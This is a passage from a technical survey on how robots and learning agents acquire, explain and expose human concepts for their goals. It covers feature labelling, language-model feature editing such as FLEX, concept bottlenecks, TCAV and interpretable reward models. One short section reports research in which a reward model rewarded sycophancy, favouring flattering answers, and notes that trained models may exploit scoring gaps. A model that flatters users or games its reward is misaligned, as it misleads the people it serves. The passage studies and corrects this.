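| Calibrated features | Compares two states on one feature | 50–100 answers per feature | 12 people |

These amounts are modest. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few papers to report how long the teaching took. Its user taught an agent to land a spacecraft in a computer game by marking video frames as examples of useful states, such as "level and nearly still". The user had to label about 400 frames to get a reliable classifier, and took about an hour to define four behaviours. Participants in the calibrated-features study answered 250 questions in 70 to 90 minutes, including instructions and questionnaires, so they spent an average of at most about 20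 seconds on each question. If each label took five seconds, PRESCA's longest lesson would take about half an hour.

Half an hour of teaching is reasonable for a concept the robot will use for years, but not for every small preference. Sharing lessons between users would help, and the similarity study suggests it can work. The calibrated-features study gives a reason for caution, because people may agree on what "distance from the utensil" means and still disagree about how much a sharp edge should change it. A household could probably download the basic concept of distance but would have to teach the robot its own adjustment for sharp edges.

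We can learn less from the experiments about the total effort of teaching, because they left out what may be the hardest step, working out which feature to teach. The human teachers all knew this from the start. Bobu and colleagues say they haven't tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, as someone would after pushing the robot arm away on instinct. The settings were also small. Far fewer wrong concepts fit the lesson in a grid of 49 squares or on a table with two objects than would in a kitchen.

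### Concepts that labels miss

These methods would fail for some concepts, however patient the teacher. One reason is that the state may lack the necessary information. Bobu and colleagues give the example of an owner who wants the robot to carry her favourite mug close to the table, in case it slips. If the robot's inputs are the same for every mug, any label she gives for her favourite applies to the others too. Concepts that depend on the past can pose a similar problem. Fresh and stale coffee can look identical, so labelled images can't teach the difference unless the state also records the brewing time. A designer can sometimes add the missing information. Soni and colleagues suggest a marker that stays on once the agent has visited a certain kind of state, but somebody has to know that the marker is needed.

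Other concepts are hard to isolate. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as a feature so abstract that people might not know how to teach it. The owner can't move the arm from comfortable to uncomfortable while holding everything else fixed, because comfort depends on speed, distance, noise and whether she is expecting the coffee. She could instead rank whole deliveries by comfort, as the developers rank clips for relative attributes. The robot could then score similar deliveries for comfort, but nobody could be sure how it would score an unfamiliar one.

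Labels can also show where a concept applies but not why. Suppose the user in the Minecraft game wants the agent to avoid the storage area because it contains fragile glass jars. Her labels fit both the room and the jars, much as the owner's detours fitted both the laptop and the bowl. If the agent learns to avoid the room and someone then moves the jars into the hall, it will stay out of the empty storage area and walk through the glass.

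## Can language models supply the missing concepts?

The user in the Minecraft game could have typed "don't break the jars", and any reader would have known that the room itself didn't matter. Until a few years ago, a robot could do little with such a sentence unless somebody had already built a feature or a classifier for jars. A language model can read the sentence, guess the reason behind it and write the code for a new feature. The coffee robot's owner might then need one sentence instead of ten feature traces or 300 labels.

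### From choosing features to writing them

Early systems had a language model choose from a list. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a task, such as moving "something that holds water", and a list of 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. GPT-4 decided which items mattered, and the software blanked out everything else in the camera image before the robot learned from demonstrations. GPT-4's choices resembled those people made by hand and took a fraction of the time. In one version, the user could correct these choices before the software used them. But GPT-4 could only choose among things the simulator had already labelled.

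ALGAE, from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, writes new features:

1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations. At the start, the only feature is distance to the goal.
2. Work out the robot's best path under this reward, and pair it with a demonstration.
3. Give both paths to GPT-4o with a description of the task, and ask which missing feature best explains the difference.
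4. Have GPT-4o write the code for that feature, add it to the list, and repeat until the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration.

In one test, a simulated arm carried a coffee cup to goals it hadn't been trained on. On a scale from 0 (worst path) to 1 (best path), ALGAE scored between 0.66 and 0.90 on four preferences, such as keeping away from the laptop. Learning directly from all 97 numbers in the state scored 0.35 to 0.40. Asking the language model for every relevant feature at once, without a demonstration to compare, scored 0.51 to 0.58, so the comparison helped. However, ALGAE decided when to stop by checking the true features, which a real robot wouldn't have.

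ALGAE also still has to guess whether a detour was for the laptop or for the bowl beside it.

### Three edits from one sentence

FLEX, the October 2026 system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, gets its features from what the user types and uses demonstrations only to set their weights. It treats a correction as evidence about the user's features:

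P(Φ* | Φ, ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | Φ*, Φ) · P(Φ* | Φ)

Here Φ is the robot's current feature set, Φ* is the user's, and ℓ is the correction. The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with features Φ* would type ℓ after watching a robot with features Φ. For example, someone who cares about electronics might well type "don't spill coffee on my laptop" when the cup passes over it, but someone who cares only about the bowl almost certainly wouldn't. The second factor is the prior, which FLEX assumes is uniform.

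FLEX has GPT-4o propose the new feature set in three steps, without calculating these probabilities. Suppose the coffee robot has features for path length, cup angle and closeness to the bowl, and its owner types the sentence about her laptop.

1. **Add.** GPT-4o judges whether the existing features already cover the correction. They don't, so it names one new feature, closeness to the laptop, and writes the code for it.
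2. **Generalise.** GPT-4o states the purpose of the correction, such as protecting devices from liquid. It then broadens any feature that this purpose applies to, so closeness to the laptop becomes closeness to electronics.
3. **Mask.** GPT-4o considers each feature separately and removes those the task doesn't need, here closeness to the bowl.

The order matters because a new feature may need broadening, and the decision about what to remove should use the final version of each feature. The robot then relearns the weights from demonstrations, so a correction such as "stay even further away" does not affect them, even though it is about how much the distance matters.

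The owner's sentence fits "laptops", "electronics" and "metal objects". With a uniform prior, the formula does little to favour one over another, so in practice the choice depends on GPT-4o's estimate of what people mean.

It also depends on what developers have written about each object. FLEX can broaden a feature only to a property on the object's list. The laptop's list is "laptop, rectangular, metal, electronic". If developers have also listed the heated mug as electronic, the robot will keep coffee away from the mug.

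The prompts also tell GPT-4o to average a feature over all matching objects, which can hide a risk to one of them. With one laptop on the desk and a weight of −2, the direct route has a closeness of 0.6 and a return of −2.2, as before. Adding three devices far from both routes would lower the average closeness to 0.15 and raise the return to −1.3. That is higher than the detour's −1.4, so the robot would now carry the coffee over the laptop.

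### How well the edits worked

The first experiment used a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, a fridge was irrelevant, and the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Seven scenarios started with different faults in the feature set. The experiment compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list of features and only removes them, and with a single prompt that asked GPT-4o for a complete new list.

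| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Only removes | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The scores use the same scale from 0 to 1. The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three edits, so methods limited to one kind of edit were bound to do badly. The single prompt is a fairer comparison because it could make all three. It used the same language model as FLEX but did much worse in most scenarios, so breaking the problem into steps helped.

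In separate trials of each step, GPT-4o made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain an error. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of these errors do little harm on a small grid.

A second experiment used a simulated arm and five corrections in a row. This was the sequence for carrying coffee:

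| Objects on the table | Correction | Edit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | "Go near the bowl" | Add the bowl |
| Bowl and laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| Bowl overlapping the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
| Phone overlapping the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None that the user can see |
| Phone only | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise to electronics |

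The first correction is a mistake by the user, who doesn't care about the bowl. In the fourth row, a robot with only a laptop feature behaves perfectly, because any path that avoids the laptop also avoids the phone. So the user approves, and the fault appears only when someone removes the laptop. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. The results also cover two similar sequences, in which the arm kept a candle away from flammable things and a bowling ball away from fragile ones.

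Twelve people then typed their own corrections for FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unwanted changes. The difference between FLEX and the method that only removes features was significant only for understanding intent. The researchers had told participants which preference to teach and shown them the ideal path, so the study tested how FLEX handles people's wording but not whether it can learn people's own preferences.

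GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer wrong edits. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* also acknowledges that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A newer model may not help much with those, because knowing more about people in general doesn't reveal what a particular owner wants.

### Other uses of the same sentence

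FLEX needs named features, but a sentence can also guide a network that learns from raw numbers. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), the state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and orientations of the robot's hand and the things around it. GPT-4o reads an instruction and marks each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). Training then adds a penalty whenever an irrelevant number affects the reward:

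L_mask = Σ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

A simpler option is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. This worked well with perfect marks but poorly with GPT-4o's, probably because the network can't recover a number that GPT-4o has wrongly set to zero. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. A network that received the instruction only as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well.

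Hwang and colleagues also tested vague instructions. If someone says only "stay away" while guiding the arm around the laptop, GPT-5 compares the movement with the shortest path and suggests what they meant. FLEX does the reverse, using the sentence to clarify what the demonstrations are about. GPT-5 found the right meaning 76.4% of the time, in a fairly easy test where only one thing mattered in each case.

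*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps both the features and the reward unchanged. It uses GPT-4o to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, then to decide which new objects should count as ones the robot already knows. If the purpose is to keep liquid away from things it would ruin, a phone counts as a laptop, and the robot can apply its old reward to the phone without retraining. GPT-4o would probably know that a heated mug is made to hold liquid, so GIFT might handle the mug better than a list of properties would.

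Across four simulated tasks with over 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT outperformed methods based on how objects look or on similar words at predicting which of two paths a simulated user preferred. It beat the next best method by 7% on two tasks and 20% on the other two. When the task was to pack art supplies, for example, the method based on similar words favoured a toothbrush over modelling clay because the robot had trained with a paintbrush.

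But the demonstrations often fit several purposes. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want art supplies in general, including clay, or only painting supplies. Amin and colleagues report that language models can vary unpredictably in how general a purpose they infer. GIFT also has no way to abstain when its inference is uncertain.

### Robots that ask

A robot could instead ask about what it doesn't know. The robot of Merker and colleagues, described earlier, names any feature that varied widely across the demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations of it. How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate teachers who attend to it and teachers who ignore it. Suppose the owner's distance from the laptop varies by an amount that is nine times as common among simulated teachers who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it. If the robot initially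 considered it equally likely that she was attending to the laptop or ignoring it, it is now 90% sure that she was ignoring it.

When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high β and the other features a low one. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations. The robot can therefore learn about the laptop from the new demonstrations without forgetting what it learned from the original ones about keeping the cup upright.

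Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they either got no guidance, watched the robot's current behaviour or heard which feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. These differences were small but statistically significant, and they stopped being significant when the researchers gave the named feature the same extra weight in all three conditions. Most of the benefit may therefore come from how the new demonstrations are weighted, but the extra weight is justified only if the robot has told people which feature to attend to.

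Participants didn't find it less work when the robot named the feature, and only five of the twelve preferred it. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test how well the robot finds gaps in real people's teaching.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out that requesting more demonstrations burdens someone who has already struggled to give them. Their robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which is better. It starts from a prior that keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats every weight for the neglected features as equally plausible, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. It then picks the two paths for which the person's answer should provide the most information about the weights. These paths usually differ in the neglected features.

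In simulation, this prior improved the score by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with a standard method that trusts the demonstrations on every feature. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one particular set-up. In a study with 12 people, both the new prior and naming the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better with the other. Participants also found the questions easier when they knew the feature. (The robot again had the correct list of neglected features. With a wrong list, it would discard good information and ask about the wrong things.)

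Naming a feature has a drawback, though. If the owner thinks only about distance to the laptop, her answers don't show how she would trade it off against keeping the cup level. In simulations where the robot named its one neglected feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

### What people leave out

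These systems help only if people mention what matters. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 750 instructions by showing 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asking how they would tell another person to do each one. For one-step tasks, the average instruction had 9.1 words and contained 95% of the necessary information about actions, objects and destinations. For tasks with three or more steps, it had only 15.8 words and contained 74%. The share of information stated directly, without relying on the scene, fell from 89% to 27%.

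Xu and Wu then tested three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The strongest one, π0.5, succeeded 38.0% of the time across 120 simulated tasks when the instruction spelled everything out. The table shows how much its success rate fell when one kind of information was missing.

| What the instruction leaves open | Example | Drop in success (percentage points) |
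|---|---|---|
| Details that are visible in the scene | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 2.8 |
| The action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 |
| Separate steps, grouped under one verb | "Put the mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 |
| Separate steps, described as a set | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 |
| The object and destination | "Put it away" | 11.1 |
| The intended result | "I want to clear the table" | 15.2 |

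The model did fairly well when it could find the missing details by looking, but not when it had to work out the goal or divide it into steps. People leave out the steps more often as tasks get longer, which is also when leaving them out does the most harm.

Missing information was only part of the problem. Even with the complete instruction, robots succeeded more often at tasks with several steps when they received the steps one at a time. In one model, the success rate rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps helped further. These changes didn't supply a missing concept, but the models performed better because the situations more closely resembled their training.

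The study has two limitations here. Participants wrote for another person, and they might be more explicit with a robot. The study also measured whether people mention the task itself, not whether they mention conditions such as keeping the laptop dry, which they may leave out even more often.

A language model could expand "I want to clear the table" into a list of commands for the robot, but it would first have to decide whether the newspaper covering the phone is rubbish or something the owner is still reading.

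### Typical people and this one

A language model fills such gaps with what people usually mean. This is a sensible starting point when nothing else is known about the user, but it can override what a particular user wants.

In Merker and colleagues' experiments, the wooden bowl is one of four irrelevant objects that GPT-5.2 removes before the robot looks for neglected features. They ask the model which features "a typical human would consider necessary" and tell it to reject any whose effect on the task is unclear. Suppose the bowl had belonged to the owner's grandmother and coffee would stain it. A robot that filters features this way would never ask about the bowl, however inconsistently its owner avoided it in demonstrations.

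It would be safer to treat the model's output as a prior that evidence can overturn. Suppose the language model assigns a 99% probability that the bowl doesn't matter, and the bowl is the only thing on the direct route. With the numbers used earlier, each detour multiplies the odds that it does matter by about 8.2. The probability that the owner cares about the bowl would rise to about 85% after three detours and 98% after four. If the filter has deleted the feature, the robot can't learn that the bowl matters from any number of detours.

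The prior in *Asking Smarter Questions* is of this safer kind, since it keeps the weights of supposedly irrelevant features near zero without fixing them there. But when the robot also names a neglected feature, it assumes the owner's answers reflect only that feature, so her answers can't correct its belief about the bowl.

The experiments give little evidence of how often this would happen. In both studies by Merker and colleagues and in the FLEX study, the researchers told participants what to care about and chose preferences that most people share. When people in the study of calibrated features taught their own preferences, those preferences varied a lot.

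*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for a personal preference behind a change in someone's behaviour. If the owner usually takes the shortest route but goes around the bowl, the model tries to explain the detour and can query her when it is uncertain. This depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, which is hardest when the common explanation seems obvious.

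The robot could also list its features by name and let the owner mark the ones that matter. Merker and colleagues suggest something similar for the features the robot is uncertain about, but the list would also have to include those the language model would delete. With the eight features in their experiment, she could find the bowl in a few seconds. In a kitchen with hundreds of objects, she wouldn't read the whole list, so the robot would have to shorten it by guessing what people care about.

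## Can the machine explain its choices in the person's concepts?

If the coffee robot's owner can ask about one choice at a time, she doesn't have to read a long list of features. Suppose the robot has learned from her demonstrations to keep coffee away from the bowl. It takes a detour, and she assumes it is protecting her laptop. She asks why it didn't go straight across, and it answers that it avoids carrying coffee near the bowl. Now she knows what goal the robot inferred and can correct it before anyone moves the bowl. This works only because the answer uses a concept she already has.

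### "Why not do this instead?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to answer such questions in the user's own concepts. The user proposes a different plan, and the system shows that it either fails or costs more than the system's own plan. The system can use any planning method, but it needs a model of the task that it can run from different starting states and, like PRESCA, a classifier for each of the user's concepts.

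Their main example is a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A character has to reach a key, and a skull blocks the way along the lowest floor. The system plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why the character doesn't just walk left. The system simulates this and finds that the step left fails, so it looks for a missing precondition:

1. List the concepts that were false when the step failed. Any of them might be the missing precondition.
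2. Take random walks from states in the two plans, and collect states in which moving left works.
3. Cross off every concept that is false in one of those states, since moving left evidently doesn't require it.
4. Report a concept that is still on the list.

With a small made-up vocabulary, the search might go like this:

| State in which moving left works | Concepts still on the list |
|---|---|
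| (none sampled yet) | no skull on the left, on a ladder, holding the key, on the top platform |
| On the top platform, empty-handed | no skull on the left, on the top platform |
| On the lowest floor, past the skull | no skull on the left |

The explanation is that moving left failed because of the skull on the left. If the vocabulary had no concept for the skull, the last row would be empty, which would signal to the system that its vocabulary was too small. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could then highlight the important part of the image and ask the user for a concept that fits. A method like PRESCA could teach the system that concept.

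Sometimes the user's plan would work but cost more than the system's. Suppose she asks why the character doesn't attack the skull, an action the original game doesn't have. The system finds the lowest cost of attacking among the sampled states with a skull on the left, and reports that attacking in such a state costs at least 500. For a longer plan, it looks for the fewest concepts whose minimum costs add up to more than the cost of its own plan.

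The coffee robot could use the same calculation. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, six of them near the bowl, and the detour takes 14. A step normally costs 0.1, but a step near the bowl costs 0.3, so the direct route costs 2.2 and the detour 1.4. The robot only has to mention the bowl, because the six steps near it cost 1.8, which is more than the whole detour.

### How confident should the system be?

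A concept can stay on the list by luck, so Sreedharan and colleagues also calculate the probability that it really is a precondition. Let q be this probability before sampling, and p the share of all states in which the concept is true. A real precondition is true whenever the action works, while an irrelevant concept is true only a fraction p of the time. If the concept is true in a sampled state where the action works, its probability therefore rises to

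q / (q + p(1 − q))

Starting from q = 0.5, one such sample raises the probability to 83% if the concept is true in a fifth of all states, but only to 50.3% if it is true in 99% of them. (The full version allows for classifier errors, so a contrary sample lowers a concept's probability instead of removing it at once.)

This causes trouble in the skull example, because nearly every state has no skull on the left. For three of the four Montezuma questions, including the one about the skull, the system was only about 50% confident in the correct explanation, even after it ruled out every other concept. With a 90% confidence threshold, it would have withheld all three explanations. The questions about costs came from another game, and for those its confidence was above 99%.

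### Testing the explanations on people

That game was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Sreedharan and colleagues added hidden rules, such as a switch the player has to turn on before pushing the box. They chose the Montezuma concepts themselves, but for Sokoban they had 13 students play the game and describe the concepts that seemed relevant. The search found the correct explanation in every case they tried.

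They then showed people two explanations and asked which was more useful. When a plan failed, 19 of 20 participants preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only identified the failed action. When a plan cost too much, 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation to a list of each step's exact cost, but the paper's appendix gives that figure as 14, which wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Participants rated the explanations they chose at 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5 for completeness.

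A second study tested whether the explanations help people learn a rule. Whenever a player tried to push the box with the switch off, the game restarted and showed an explanation. One group got concept-based explanations, which named the missing precondition. The other group got saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a trained network's output. The 23 people with concept-based explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, and the 25 with saliency maps took 134 seconds.

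The difference is large but uncertain. The 95% margin on the slower group's average was 62 seconds, so a few very slow players probably account for much of the difference. Sreedharan and colleagues also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation. All the participants were students, and they had only one rule to learn. The concept-based explanation nearly stated that rule, while the map highlighted the switch without showing whether it should be on or off. The study is good evidence that a verbal explanation can help people more than highlighting, but anyone who knew the rule could have written the same hint. The study also tested whether people learned how a game works, whereas the coffee robot's owner has to notice that a machine has the wrong goal and correct it, which may be harder.

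### Finding a person's concept inside a network

The method above explains plans by querying a model of the task. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look inside the network that makes the decision. Their method, TCAV, represents a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, called a concept activation vector:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. Thirty of each concept were enough in one test.
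2. Record the numbers that one layer of the network computes for each picture, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
3. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the examples. This is the concept's vector, v.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the network's "zebra" score h. S is positive if making the internal numbers slightly more "striped" would raise the score.
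5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

With only two internal numbers, a gradient of (2, −1) and a stripes vector of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, more stripes would raise the network's zebra score for this picture.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if the results differ consistently from 50%. They found some expected links, such as red with fire engines, and some unwelcome ones, such as "female" with aprons.

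They also tested TCAV on networks where they could check the answer. They trained the networks on captioned pictures, then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV's results closely matched the results of this check. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for some of these networks correctly identified which one the network relied on only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

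TCAV showed that a network grading diabetic eye disease gave weight to certain aneurysms when it graded cases as mild, although those aneurysms are a sign of a later stage. The network did often overrate the severity of mild cases. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight, but TCAV only measures a network and can't change it.

### Concepts that a person can overwrite

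In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build the concepts into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts from the input, then makes its decision from that list alone. For a knee X-ray, the list might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is just a flaw in the image can set its value to zero, and the model recalculates the severity.

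Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 X-ray records with ten concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

| Test | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | 0.441 | 0.418 |
| Bird species identified wrongly | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| The same, with unfamiliar backgrounds | 62.7% | 48.2% |

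In the last test, each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind afterwards. A network that identified species by their backgrounds would be making the same mistake as learning about the bowl instead of the laptop. The bottleneck reduced this mistake, partly because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the training images showed black wings against many backgrounds.

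Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from stored labels, so the experiment didn't test whether radiologists would make them accurately or think them worth the effort. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a good method for choosing which concepts to correct can reduce the remaining error more than tenfold for the same number of corrections.

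Other researchers have put bottlenecks into agents. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a model that predicts what an agent will see. Setting the model's concept "moka pot" to zero and "pan" to one made the pots fade out of the predicted image and a pan appear. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under some assumptions, a person's corrections help an agent more if its concepts are relevant to its decisions. This gives designers a reason to leave out concepts that are easy to recognise but never change what the agent does.

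### Rewards with readable parts

Bottlenecks help most directly with specifying goals when the model's output is a reward. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from comparisons between them. If the reward model produces only a total score, people can't tell what it is rewarding.

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025), a network first scores a response on ten concepts, such as honesty and readability. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that depend on the user's prompt. To save labelling effort, the system selects the concept labels it estimates will be most informative. It learned the concepts faster this way than from randomly chosen labels, and predicted preferences about as well. But GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the system learned to score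 honesty as GPT-4o does, which may differ from how people judge it.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried this with a much longer list. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours, 89 of which they used in their experiments. They then fitted the weights to rankings of responses by language models that were following the constitution.

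The reward based on rankings by the model Gemma 3 wrongly gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of 0.3. An honest answer with an accuracy of 0.8 and no sycophancy scores 0.8, while a flattering one with an accuracy of 0.6 and a sycophancy of 1 scores 0.9, so training favours flattery. Changing the sycophancy weight to −0.3 lowers the flattering answer's score to 0.3.

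Gaebler and colleagues could identify the bad weight in familiar terms because the list included sycophancy. When they penalised that weight and retrained the models, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This also worked for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

In another experiment, a missing concept helped limit bias. The list had an item for whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but not for which gender it favours. When the researchers altered the training comparisons to favour stereotyped job advice, language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias. Those trained with the reward built from the list mostly didn't, because that reward had no direct way to represent a preference for the stereotype.

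The method can't control behaviour that isn't on the list, and a model trained to score well may find such behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues haven't tested this thoroughly, because they trained models on the best of a fixed set of responses. A model that generates new responses throughout training has more chances to exploit errors in the scoring.

Developers can also look for readable parts in a reward model they have already trained. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress the features that respond to style in six reward models. This raised accuracy on hard comparisons by an average of 7.3 percentage points without retraining. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trains whole language models to use concepts that users can inspect and edit. It suggests that developers could later reward such a model for the concepts it uses to decide, as well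 as for what it writes.

### Readable but unused

A concept can be easy to read from a network and still play no part in its decision. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and calculates three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It outputs the second value. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. Replacing the 5 with any other number would leave the output at 9, so a researcher who read i + j perfectly from the first value would be wrong to conclude that the network adds i and j before adding k.

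Larger networks do this too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, the count was easy to read from the parts that represent the objects, but changing those parts did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the equivalent parts could flip the answer even though the count was hard to read from them.

The remedy is to change the concept and see whether the decision changes. TCAV calculates the effect of a slight change, and a concept bottleneck lets anyone change the concept directly. *Prism* (2026) tested the concepts of an agent that plays the board game Go through such a bottleneck. The agent beat the program GnuGo every time. When the researchers replaced its moves with random ones wherever its most common concept was active, in 33% of positions, its win rate fell by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the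 same for a concept active in only 15.4% of positions cut the win rate to 51.8%. An explanation based only on the agent's most common concepts would therefore have understated the importance of the one that mattered most.

Reward models need the same check. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how much each part of two reward models added to the score, then swapped that part's values between a better and a worse response. In one comparison, the last layers added the most, but swapping their values had almost no effect. Swapping the values of an early part changed the score by 30 points. Other parts of a network can make up for a late change, but later layers can't recover what an early layer has lost. This is weak evidence about reward models in general, since Nadaf tested only one pair of responses for each quality.

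Sreedharan and colleagues' explanations have a related weakness. They describe the costs in the system's model of the task, so they explain a choice only if the system used those costs to choose its plan.

### Concepts that leak

In a bottleneck, the decision does depend on the concepts, but their values may carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose the coffee robot has one concept, "near the laptop", with values from 0 to 1. The robot's first part could output 0.90 when the laptop is alone and 0.92 when the bowl is beside it. The owner reads both as "near the laptop", but the second part can learn to take the detour only above 0.91. The robot would then be avoiding the bowl, although the only concept the owner sees is "near the laptop".

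Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning the predicted concept Ĉ contains more information about the outcome Y than the true concept C does. Leakage makes both explanations and corrections unreliable. When Koh and colleagues gave concept accuracy very little weight in training, replacing the predicted X-ray concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, presumably because the second part of the model had come to rely on the extra information in the predicted concepts.

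One way to prevent this leak is to train the second part separately, using only the true concepts, so that it never learns to use anything hidden in the predicted values. In the bird test, this raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%. Another way is to penalise any extra information during training. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained this way became more accurate with every group of concepts that the researchers corrected. Limiting concepts to yes or no weakens the leak but does not stop it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

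A low leakage score doesn't by itself show that a model uses its concepts to reach its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so no information leaks through them into the answer.

If the list of concepts is incomplete, an engineer may also add a direct path from the camera image to the decision. The robot can then react to things that aren't on the list, but correcting the concept "near the laptop" may no longer change its route, because the direct path can also carry information about the laptop.

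### Explanations that agree with the user

Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's concepts can easily reinforce that user's confirmation bias. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has given it a classifier for "near the laptop" but none for "near the bowl", because she doesn't think the bowl matters. The bowl is beside the laptop in every state the robot samples, so each step near the laptop has a cost of at least 0.3. The robot tells her that it took the detour because carrying coffee near the laptop is costly. She becomes more confident in her mistaken belief that the robot has understood her.

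The safeguards described so far don't catch this. The list of possible explanations isn't empty, so the robot doesn't detect a gap in its vocabulary. More samples from the same desk would only make it more confident, because the link between the laptop and the cost holds on that desk. TCAV's repeated tests wouldn't help either, because they reject vectors that arise by chance, and this link isn't due to chance.

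A broader vocabulary would help. The doctor in the eye-disease test found a fault because the researchers had included a concept that shouldn't have mattered for mild cases. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared database of concepts for each kind of task, which would also save each user from supplying them all. A database for desks might well include bowls, though the robot would still have to sample states where the bowl and laptop are apart.

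The owner can check the explanation by moving the laptop to the other side of the desk and leaving the bowl where it is. If the robot still goes around the bowl, its explanation was wrong.

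## Can a machine be trained to report what it knows in human terms?

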